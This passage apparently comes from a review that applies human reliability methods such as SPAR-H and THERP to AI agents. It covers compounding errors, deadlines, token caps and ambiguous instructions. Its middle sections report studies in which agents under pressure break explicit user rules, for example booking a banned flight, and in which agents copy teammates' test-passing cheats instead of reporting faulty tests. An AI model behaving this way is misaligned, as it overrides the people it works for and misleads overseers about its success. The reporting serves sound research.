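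### Errors that lead to more errors

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model had a dictionary that gave a number for each word. At every turn, it looked up the numbers for the words it was given and added them to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at a later turn.

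The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the new turn wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so wrong answers in the history make more wrong answers likely. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, which the researchers attribute to its length. Larger models also showed self-conditioning, but models that reason before they answer largely avoided it. Most current agents use such models, so the effect may now be weaker than it was in 2025.

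Human reliability analysts have long had a formula for one error leading to another. If N is the probability of an error when steps are independent, THERP gives these probabilities of an error straight after another one:

| Level of dependence | Formula | Result when N is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% |
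| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Under the formula for low dependence, there is a 1-in-20 chance that the first error makes the second certain. Otherwise, the second error has its usual probability, N. An analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging, for example, how close the two actions are in time and whether the same person performs both. In the self-conditioning experiments, the probability of an error depends on how much of the whole history is wrong, so it can keep rising as mistakes accumulate. A table with one level for each pair of steps would not capture this increase.

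Dependence does not work as a fixed multiplier either, because a first mistake raises the probability of another by a larger factor when the agent is normally more reliable. Low dependence raises an error probability of 0.01 by a factor of 6 and one of 0.001 by a factor of 51.

Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it can't change the chance of completing a task without any. If a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is r^H with or without self-conditioning. It matters when the agent could otherwise have recovered, or when the task is scored by how much of it is right.

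For the same average error rate, error-free runs are more common when errors are correlated. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 10% of steps in a ten-step task. If the mistakes are independent, 35% of runs have none, but if they all fall in the same tenth of runs, 90% have none. Khanal and colleagues overlook this when they blame correlated errors for the decline in success on longer tasks.

They also look for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making sense partway through a task. They measure this by the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, which is high when the agent uses many different tools. On the longest tasks, this measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and none from several much weaker models. But an agent stuck repeating one call has an entropy of zero. The measure probably detects varied use of tools more than confusion, which would explain why some of the best models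 had the highest rates.

### Recovery and checking

An agent that notices its mistakes can undo much of the effect of length. Suppose it makes a mistake on a share e of its steps, and finds and repairs a share c of those mistakes before they do any harm. Then

r = 1 − e(1 − c)

An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps and repairs none of them completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, r rises to 0.999 and the agent completes 90%. Checking has the same role as the recovery factor in IDHEAS-ECA.

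In *ProgramDistill*, the most successful agent checked its work the most. GPT-6 Astra looked at its own version of the application in 96 steps per run, compared with 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second. Astra also made the fewest edits, about ten per run. These habits may not explain its success, since Astra may simply be a better programmer. When Kim and colleagues asked three of the agents to rebuild whole applications, Claude Opus 5 received over four times as many views of the applications as Astra but recovered fewer features.

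What an agent checks matters more than how often it checks. Kim and colleagues used Astra to classify 977 failures from the rebuilt applications. In 59% of them, the agent never looked at the missing feature in the intact copy. In another 28%, it saw the feature but built something that gave the wrong result. Agents often confirmed that the code ran, or tested a related feature, without repeating the action that failed. In one case, Astra rebuilt card dragging on a board, but a card dropped in the middle ended up in the wrong place. After its last relevant edit, Astra tested other parts of the board but not the dragging.

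Notes are a less promising remedy, at least in their simplest form. Khanal and colleagues gave each model a scratchpad for important observations and showed it the contents at every turn. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, the scratchpad made six of the ten models worse and made little difference to the other four. Writing notes used some of the limited steps, and old notes took up space in the context.

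They recommend dividing long tasks into short segments and restarting the agent for each one. A restart removes earlier mistakes from the context, which should reduce self-conditioning, but the chance of completing the whole task still follows r^H. DeepSeek V3 succeeded at 92.9% of the shortest tasks. If a long task consisted of four such segments, the model would complete all four 74% of the time, which is worse than the 80% it achieved on the longest tasks in a single run.

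Dividing a task into segments helps much more if something checks each segment and the agent can try again. If the check is perfect and attempts are independent, one retry per segment would raise DeepSeek V3's chance of completing all four to 98%. Tests can provide such a check for some software. They are less useful for mistakes that can't be reversed, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, because the check has to come before the action.

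## What do deadlines and pressure do to an agent?

Checking takes time, and an agent may be short of it. "Time pressure" can mean any of three operating conditions:

- A clock runs while the model computes, so an answer can arrive too late to use.
- The harness stops the model after a fixed number of tokens or steps.
- The prompt says that time is short, which may or may not be true.

A running clock and a token cap both limit how much a model can write. An answer that needs 1,000 tokens, for example, doesn't fit under a cap of 500. Urgent wording sets no such limit, and although the model may write less in response, it doesn't do so reliably. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked to think for 256, and 735 when asked to think for 1,024. Its accuracy was about the same in both cases.

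### A clock that runs while the model computes

A model cannot tell how long it has been working unless the harness puts the time into its context. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested how much this matters in simulated job negotiations. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, one acting as a hiring manager and one as a candidate, bargained over salary, start date and other terms. Each negotiation had a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and the simulation deducted the time it would take to speak each message aloud. The agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also gave the number of seconds left.

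The agents could negotiate well enough, since the same model reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time with a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock. Under the clock, the agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and five were enough for a deal in 99% of the turn-limited negotiations. They therefore had enough turns but kept bargaining until the time ran out. The countdown made them much more likely to accept an offer but hardly changed the value of the offers they made.

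Sehgal and colleagues later told the agents to estimate the remaining time themselves before each action. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Deadline stated once | Countdown | Told to track the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

The countdown helped all three models but had little or no effect on several others. Tracking the time worked better than the countdown for one of the three and did nothing for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal with or without the countdown, so the test can't show whether it had trouble with time or with this kind of bargaining.

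Reasoning longer before each action can improve the action but leaves less time to act. Both effects appear in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone where time passes while the model generates text. In one time-sensitive task, the agent must message colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. The next table gives GPT-5's success rate at three levels of reasoning effort.

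| Reasoning effort | Carrying out a series of actions | Searching for information | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 26.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% |

The time-sensitive scores are all so low that their order alone is not very informative. Froger and colleagues ran a better test by stopping the clock during generation. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, so slowness alone accounted for about a third of its failures. Some of the other failures may be due to the harness, because a few tasks need several actions at nearly the same moment and the harness allowed only one at a time. The running clock multiplied the probability of failure by about 1.5, from 65.6% to 100%, an increase that no finite multiplier on the odds could produce.

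### The answers that arrive late

A deadline does more harm when the answers it cuts off are the most useful ones. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested this with simulated laboratory samples. Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject each sample, and the system rejected the sample automatically if the answer came late. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point, and rejecting earned about 0. Letting the model think before answering raised the average payoff by 0.123 with 60 seconds per decision, but by only 0.005 with 2.1 seconds, because barely half of the answers produced with thinking arrived in time.

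Barazandeh and colleagues then recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions and applied the 2.1-second deadline afterwards, so the deadline could not affect the answers. When the model had the option to think, answers that missed the deadline were worth an average of 0.251 more than rejecting, while those that met it were worth only 0.051 more. In 96% of the answers that met the deadline, the model had not used that option. Its answers were worth most on the decisions where it thought longer.

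An evaluator who measured speed and quality separately would miss this. About 45% of the thinking answers arrived in time, and the average answer was worth 0.161, so multiplying the two predicts a payoff of 0.073. The actual payoff was 0.023. If t is the share of answers that arrive in time, the prediction is too high by

t(1 − t) × (average value of late answers − average value of punctual answers)

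which here is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.200, or about 0.050. The error disappears only if late and punctual answers are equally valuable, or if the deadline lets through all of the answers or none. Comparing only similar decisions lowered the prediction to 0.047, still twice the actual payoff. Multiplying two averages fails here because they are related, a problem that also affects human performance shaping factors that overlap.

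The result depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already made good decisions without thinking, and Barazandeh and colleagues could not detect that thinking helped it or that the deadline changed how much thinking helped.

Requests from other users can also slow an agent down. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to one graphics processor from 8 to 56, the share of Qwen3-8B's thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The processor produced three times as many tokens per second in total, but generated each answer about half as fast. An agent tested on a quiet server could therefore miss most of its deadlines on a busy one, even with the same model and prompt.

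### Caps on tokens

A cap often covers both a model's reasoning and its answer. If the reasoning uses all the tokens, there is no answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, expressed accuracy under a cap of b tokens as

accuracy = F(b) × A + (1 − F(b)) × B

F(b) is the share of problems on which the model finishes reasoning within the cap. A is its accuracy on those problems, and B is its accuracy on the rest, where a program tries to extract an answer from the unfinished text. On school mathematics with a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of the problems. It got 99.0% of those right and 31.8% of the others. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 56.9%, which matches what Nie and colleagues measured because the equation is true by definition.

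The formula still explains the shape of the curve. For a single problem, accuracy can jump from near zero to near certainty once the cap is long enough for the reasoning. Average accuracy over many problems rises more gradually because they need different amounts of reasoning. It rises steeply where many problems first fit under the cap, and flattens once nearly all of them do. Qwen3-8B went from 18.0% at 256 tokens to 56.9% at 512. Without reasoning, it scored 87.5% and 93.1% at the same caps, and the reasoning version caught up only at 2,048 tokens. The larger Qwen3.5-27B scored only 18.4% with reasoning at 512 tokens, because it wrote longer reasoning and almost never finished.

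*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) appears to contradict this. It reports almost no change in accuracy on the same school mathematics problems from 256 thinking tokens upwards, probably because its limit applied only to the thinking and left room for an answer. Some of the thinking may also have moved into the answer, where the limit did not count it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) that models forced to stop thinking early on hard problems often kept reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times as long.

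The benefit of reasoning also depends on the difficulty of the task. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives results for Grok 4.20 with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the failure rate was 1.8 times as high on MATH-500, a set of competition problems (41.4% versus 23.4%), and 25 times as high on the harder AIME 2025 (90.0% versus 3.6%).

Raising the token cap doesn't always help, because some runs never finish. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven small open models up to 32,000 tokens for each programming task. In several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the runs used all their tokens while still reasoning. Of all the runs that ran out this way, 94% had fallen into a loop, repeating the same passage, so a larger cap would probably just have made most of the loops longer.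 Turning reasoning off sometimes worked about as well, because the model then produced some code to test.

### Words that say time is short

Urgent wording can help or harm, depending on what the model would otherwise have done. In the job negotiations, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a short note on every message, saying that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest made more deals with this note than with the countdown. The note never changed, so it contained no information about the time left. It probably worked because the agents had been holding out too long, so any pressure to settle would have helped.

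Wu and colleagues interrupted models in the middle of their reasoning and asked them to answer faster. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on competition mathematics and hard programming problems. Much of the loss came from runs in which the model stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call panic. The models still had nearly all of their token allowance, so the wording caused these errors, not a shortage of tokens. The study used single prompts rather than agent tasks, but an agent that receives an impatient message halfway through a hard calculation is in much the same position.

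Sometimes the stated deadline makes little difference. In the laboratory simulation, Barazandeh and colleagues compared prompts that gave the true deadline with prompts that allowed 60 seconds. The estimated payoff changed by at most 0.02, although the true change could be about twice that size.

No single multiplier for urgent wording would fit both tasks, because it would have to be below 1 for the negotiation and above 1 for the mathematics. A single multiplier for the effect of noise on people has the same problem, because the effect depends on how tired they are.

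### Errors and violations

An operator who opens the wrong valve because two labels look alike has made an error, while one who skips a required check to finish on time has committed a violation, which in human factors means a deliberate departure from a rule. The two need different remedies. A clearer label can prevent the error, but someone who skips a check on purpose already knows the rule, so a manager has to change the schedule, the incentives or the equipment to prevent the violation.

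Pressure can cause agents to break rules as well as make errors. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) built 1,000 test cases from a set of medical scenarios and three benchmarks covering travel planning, websites and software tools. The study added strict rules and gave the agent goals that were hard or impossible to reach without breaking them. In one case, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9:00 without booking a flight, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent tried the trains, said the ban would lead to failure, and booked a flight as an exception. Without the urgency, it explained that no permitted route existed and refused.

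| Model | Rule checks passed, low to high pressure | Goals reached, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% to 54.5% | 60.9% to 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% to 46.8% | 66.3% to 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% to 39.7% | 48.1% to 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% to 32.8% | 12.2% to 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% to 32.2% | 13.1% to 9.2% |

Under pressure, GPT-4o appeared more reliable when measured by goals, with its failure rate falling from 39.1% to 31.0% (a multiplier of 0.8), but the share of rule checks it failed rose from 28.9% to 45.5% (a multiplier of 1.6). The goal measure counts both a forbidden flight that arrives on time and a justified refusal of an impossible task as successes, so it can't separate good behaviour from bad in these cases.

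In an earlier test with travel plans, Jiang and Tang lengthened the task to more than 50 steps or made the tools unreliable, without adding urgent wording. The agents followed fewer of the rules in both cases. Compliance fell most for the user's explicit requirements, such as the budget, room type, cuisine or a ban on flying, and less for common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. A plausible reason is that an ordinary travel plan already follows common-sense rules, while the agent has to retrieve the user's specific budget from its context.

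It is hard to tell whether an agent that broke a rule forgot it or overrode it. Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o read each agent's reasoning and score it from 0 to 5, where 2 means that the agent forgot or misunderstood the rule and 5 means that it argued for breaking it. As agents, GPT-4o averaged 4.6 and Qwen3-8B averaged 1.6. Jiang and Tang concluded that better reasoning speeds up the decline in rule-keeping. Five models are too few to show this, and Llama 3 70B's rule-keeping fell the least even though it scored 3.5.

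Repeating the rule is a more direct test, since a reminder should help an agent that forgot the rule but do little for one that overrode it. When Jiang and Tang stated the rules prominently and repeatedly, the share of checks passed under high pressure rose from 32.8% to 40.9% for Qwen3-32B and fell from 54.5% to 51.1% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Qwen forgetting the rules and GPT-4o overriding them, although the differences are small and both models were old by late 2026. Removing the urgent wording and raw error messages before they reached the planner helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more, raising its result from 46.8% to 55.8%.

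### When a teammate cheats

Other agents can give an agent a reason to break a rule even when there is no time pressure. The closest factor in SPAR-H is work processes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to pass particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

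Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated on 7% of the problems. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The size of this effect depends on the baseline. The team instructions said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone raised cheating to 44% among single agents with no teammates' work to read. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%. An analyst could therefore give a teammate's example a multiplier of 13 relative to a single agent that wasn't given the sentence, or 2.2 relative to one that was.

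Models also differed widely. GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases when the record contained one accepted cheat, compared with 9% when it contained none. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents may copy a teammate's cheat because they take the system's acceptance of it as permission, or because it shows them code that works. Vaid found evidence of both. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was recorded as accepted than when it was recorded as rejected. But 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it, which is hard to explain by permission alone. An honest teammate's warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat: 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had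 no label.

An accepted cheat seems to influence later behavior mostly through the context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A harness could therefore limit the spread of cheating by starting each task with a new context, much as it can with self-conditioning.

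These violations would look like improvements in an ordinary success rate. A company that judged its agents by the visible tests would see the success rate on these problems rise from 7% to 94% as cheating spread.

### Comparison with operators who are short of time

Agents fail more often when they have less time or fewer tokens, like the operators that SPAR-H describes, provided that the limit is real and they would have used the time or tokens it removes. The table shows the results of halving the allowance in four cases. The negotiation figures come from runs without the simulated speaking time.

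| Allowance cut in half | Failure rate | Multiplier for probability | Multiplier for odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, 60 to 30 seconds, no countdown | 17% to 99% | 5.8 | about 480 |
| Negotiation, 60 to 30 seconds, with countdown | 4% to 16% | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, 512 to 256 tokens | 43.1% to 82.0% | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning, 512 to 256 tokens | 6.9% to 12.5% | 1.8 | 1.9 |

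The two negotiation rows use the same model and the same clock, and differ only in whether the agents could see the time. For human operators, the time available and the time they think they have are usually related, but a researcher can change either one separately for agents.

Extra time helps an agent less reliably than SPAR-H implies. An operator with ten spare minutes may go back and check the gauges, but an agent that has given its answer normally stops. More reasoning does not always help either. Barazandeh and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 made much better laboratory decisions with a little thinking than with none, but they detected no further gain at higher effort. Small models stuck in a loop do not benefit from a larger allowance.

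SPAR-H rates the time available against the time the task requires. GPT-5's results on time-sensitive tasks fit this rating better than they seem to, because higher reasoning effort increases the time required while the deadline stays the same. A human operator who read the whole manual during an emergency would have the same difficulty. Urgent wording does not fit the rating, because it can improve or ruin an agent's results without changing the time available.

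## What do ambiguous instructions cost?

An agent with plenty of time can still fail because its instructions don't make clear what the user wants. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 software tasks based on real freelance jobs. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25% of the tasks when it had the complete requirements and 94% when it had only the client's incomplete request. When it could question a simulated client before starting work, it failed 51%.

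An instruction can be unclear in several ways. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, describe an office task in which the agent makes a formatted copy of a spreadsheet, with sky-blue headers (colour code #87CEEB) and horizontally centred values. Small changes to this task give an example of each problem:

- Ambiguity means that an instruction has several readings. If the user asks only for "centred" values, the agent could centre them horizontally, vertically or both.
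- Underspecification means that the instruction leaves out something the agent needs. If the user asks for a new header colour without naming one, nothing points to sky blue.
- Conflict means that the agent can't follow all of its instructions. Suppose the user asks for sky-blue headers, but the company's style guide requires grey ones.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put 1,131 such problems into 300 programming and database tasks. They classed 42% as missing information, 36% as ambiguous and 22% as contradictory. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, one task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. They classed this as missing information, but "quick" is also ambiguous.

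### How a gap becomes an error

A language model can nearly always fill in whatever an instruction leaves out with a plausible value, because it has learned from text what usually goes there. An agent asked to colour some spreadsheet headers, but not told which colour, might choose dark blue. The spreadsheet accepts any colour, so the guess goes unnoticed.

Later steps then depend on the guess. An agent counting quick pit stops may decide that "quick" means under 25 seconds, write a query with that limit and report the result. If the user meant something else, the report will be wrong even if every later step is correct. On long tasks, one error can also make further errors more likely. Checking may not help, because an agent that has misread a request will probably test its work against the same misreading.

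Models sometimes guess correctly when instructions are vague. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 3 Coder a vague report about how a program interprets two-digit years. The model chose the correct rule by drawing on its knowledge of internet and programming standards. It may also have seen the actual fix in its training data, since the report came from a public benchmark.

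Vague details can lower an agent's success rate more than missing details. When Pu and colleagues deleted details from office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the altered tasks. When they replaced details with phrases such as "the file", it succeeded on 19.2%. They suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion can make it easier to notice that information is missing.

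### Removing information from a complete instruction

Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 bug reports and feature requests that human reviewers had judged complete and had GPT-4o summarize them without the important details. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary after questioning a simulated user who had the full report. After asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These percentages include tasks the agents could solve from the summary alone, so they make the recovery look larger than it is. The summaries also left out more than real users usually do, since even a poor bug report often includes an error message.

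Two studies from 2026 used longer tasks. Pu and colleagues made 285 altered tasks by removing one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks. They counted a task as failed only if all three runs failed, and the table averages their results over four or five models. The rows for *SWE-Clar* count single runs.

| Tasks | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete, may ask | Share of loss recovered |
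|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 94% | 51% | 62% |
| *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash | 29% | 95% | 61% | 52% |
| *LHAW*, tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 4% | 56% | 27% | 56% |
| *LHAW*, software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 9% | 27% | 21% | 33% |
| *LHAW*, office work (TheAgentCompany) | 34% | 70% | 63% | 19% |

The three middle columns give failure rates. The *LHAW* rates depend heavily on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They started from tasks that their reference models could do at least in part, which keeps failures on the complete versions low. They then chose a fixed mix of altered tasks. In the tool-use row, half of these were tasks that agents had always failed in trials without the missing information. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of that half and on 90% of the tasks where agents had reliably inferred what was missing.

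The kind of missing information matters too. On the tool-use tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded 92% of the time when the instructions lacked background knowledge, such as the meaning of a technical term, and 37% when they lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a date range. Only about a dozen tasks lacked background knowledge, but the difference makes sense because a model may already know what a technical term means, while only the user knows which date range they have in mind.

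### One instruction in several messages

Sometimes the missing information arrives late. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split about 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. The researchers ran each conversation ten times with each of fifteen models, across six kinds of task that included coding and database queries.

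Scores were 39% lower on average when models got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. GPT-4.1's success rate on database queries, for example, fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. The drop occurred even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations, where a model could answer after every message and keep its best score.

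Laban and colleagues divide the loss into lost ability and added unreliability. They measure ability, which they call aptitude, as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could therefore still solve most of the problems on a good run, but their scores varied much more from run to run.

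The division between aptitude and unreliability is less informative than it seems, because four of the six kinds of task have answers that are either right or wrong. A model that solves such a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in six runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. A large fall in the success rate can therefore appear entirely as unreliability.

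Another of their tests gives better evidence about the cause. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got the list of pieces in a fresh conversation, but 76.6 when it got the same list at the end of a conversation in which it had already received the pieces one by one. It had all the information both times, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered the score. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose full answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep relying on those answers after the user had supplied the facts.

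Newer models still have this problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on GPT-5 and later models and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model can retrieve documents. The retrieval method that did best on complete questions lost the most points when the question came in pieces.

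The simplest remedy is to collect all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation with it. A harness could do this automatically once the user has finished explaining, although it may be hard to tell when the user has finished.

### Whether agents ask when they should

An agent that can ask questions still has to notice when it should. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a random mix of full reports and summaries, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. In the mild version, they told agents to ask if anything was unclear. In the strong version, they told agents that success depended on having all the details. In the table, a question about a full report counts as needless, and a summary the agent asked nothing about counts as missed.

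| Model | Needless, mild | Missed, mild | Needless, strong | Missed, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at telling the two kinds of report apart without asking more needless questions. Llama asked about nearly everything when strongly encouraged to ask questions, and Qwen never asked any.

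More recent models also differ widely in how often they ask questions. On the software tasks in *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its 88% on the complete tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On the information tasks, where these users most often left out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

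Many of the questions were also poor. The models in *PersonaCUABench* asked 609 questions between them. Of these, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements.

A task with several gaps is especially hard because missing one can be enough to fail. Trinh and colleagues put three to five gaps in each task and kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2% of the gaps, and its success rate over three attempts fell from 90.7% with full information to 39.3%. If it found each gap independently, it would find all the gaps in a four-gap task in 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs 36% of the time, which is close to the measured rate. GPT-5.4 asked about 22.7% of the gaps. The same calculation gives a success rate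 below 1%, but the model achieved 17.3%. It may have asked most of its useful questions on the same few tasks.

Agents can't always ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues took away the tools for inspecting the database, Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%, because most of them became apparent only during the work. In some failed runs, Opus 4.6 noticed a gap and wrote that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

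The user's answer to a clarifying question can also be wrong. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. Given the original request, the agent asked nothing and succeeded. A real user might know the right year, but people also give wrong answers about details they haven't checked.

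Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by rewarding questions that targeted a gap and penalizing irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. ClarifyGPT instead has the model write several programs from the same request and asks about differences in how they behave. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method produces many needless questions, while agents left to decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary ones.

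The prompt's description of the user can also affect how many questions an agent asks and how much asking helps. Over 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they told it the user was very busy. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one.

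### When a reasonable reading counts as a failure

If the instruction for the spreadsheet no longer names a colour, an agent that makes the headers green has done what the user asked. A checker written for the original task would still look for sky blue and record a failure.

Pu and colleagues tried to remove such cases. If someone shortens "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users", the shortened instruction is a valid new task, and an agent that lists everyone has done it correctly. They dropped an altered task if every run gave the same answer and a language model judged that the answer met the new instruction, which removed 18 of 233 office tasks. But the filter would miss a task on which one run chose green headers and another chose grey, because the answers differ.

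In *HiL-Bench*, every gap must have exactly one correct resolution, which the agent can't work out or guess. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether agents ask, but it doesn't reliably show how often a guess would satisfy a real user. Li, Wang and colleagues ran a second correct program for each task to confirm that their tests accept different designs. But the tests also require particular commands and output formats, some of which an agent can learn only from the client. GPT-5.6 Luna may therefore have written useful software with the wrong interface for some of the 94% of tasks it failed without asking.

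The grader can affect the measured failure rate more than the agent's ability does. If a request has three equally likely readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that picks a reading at random will fail at least two-thirds of the time, however well it does the work. If the grader accepted all three, the measured effect of ambiguity would be zero.

*SWE-Clar* measured what agents understood separately from what they built. One copy of each agent answered questions about the requirements after talking to the client, while another copy wrote the software. Depending on the model, the software passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the first copy explained correctly, and for 34% to 68% of those it got wrong. Misunderstanding is therefore a cause of failure in these tasks, but agents also sometimes fail to build what they can explain.

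### Comparison with an operator's procedures

SPAR-H's multipliers for poor, incomplete and missing procedures make sense only if the operator is still trying to do the same task. If a procedure for starting a pump leaves out a step, the operator still knows from training, alarms and colleagues that the pump has to run. An agent may have only the user's request from which to infer the goal, so a gap in the request can lead it to competently do a different task.

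This calls for a different formula. Let p be the probability of failure with complete instructions, and g the probability that the agent settles on the task the user meant. If every other reading counts as a failure, then

probability of failure = 1 − g(1 − p)

For GPT-5.6 Luna in *SWE-Clar*, p is 0.25 and the failure rate without questions is 0.94, so g is 0.06/0.75, or 0.08. When the model can question the client, g rises to 0.65. The formula has the same form as IDHEAS-ECA's probabilistic sum, with 1 − g as one of the error probabilities.

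Incomplete requirements multiplied the odds of failure by about 47 for both Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, close to SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 for a missing procedure. But this multiplier would change if the models became better programmers, even if the requests were just as ambiguous. Suppose Luna's failure rate with complete requirements fell from 25% to 5% while g stayed at 0.08. Its failure rate without questions would fall only from 94% to 92%, but the multiplier would rise from 47 to about 230.

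## What happens when the environment changes?

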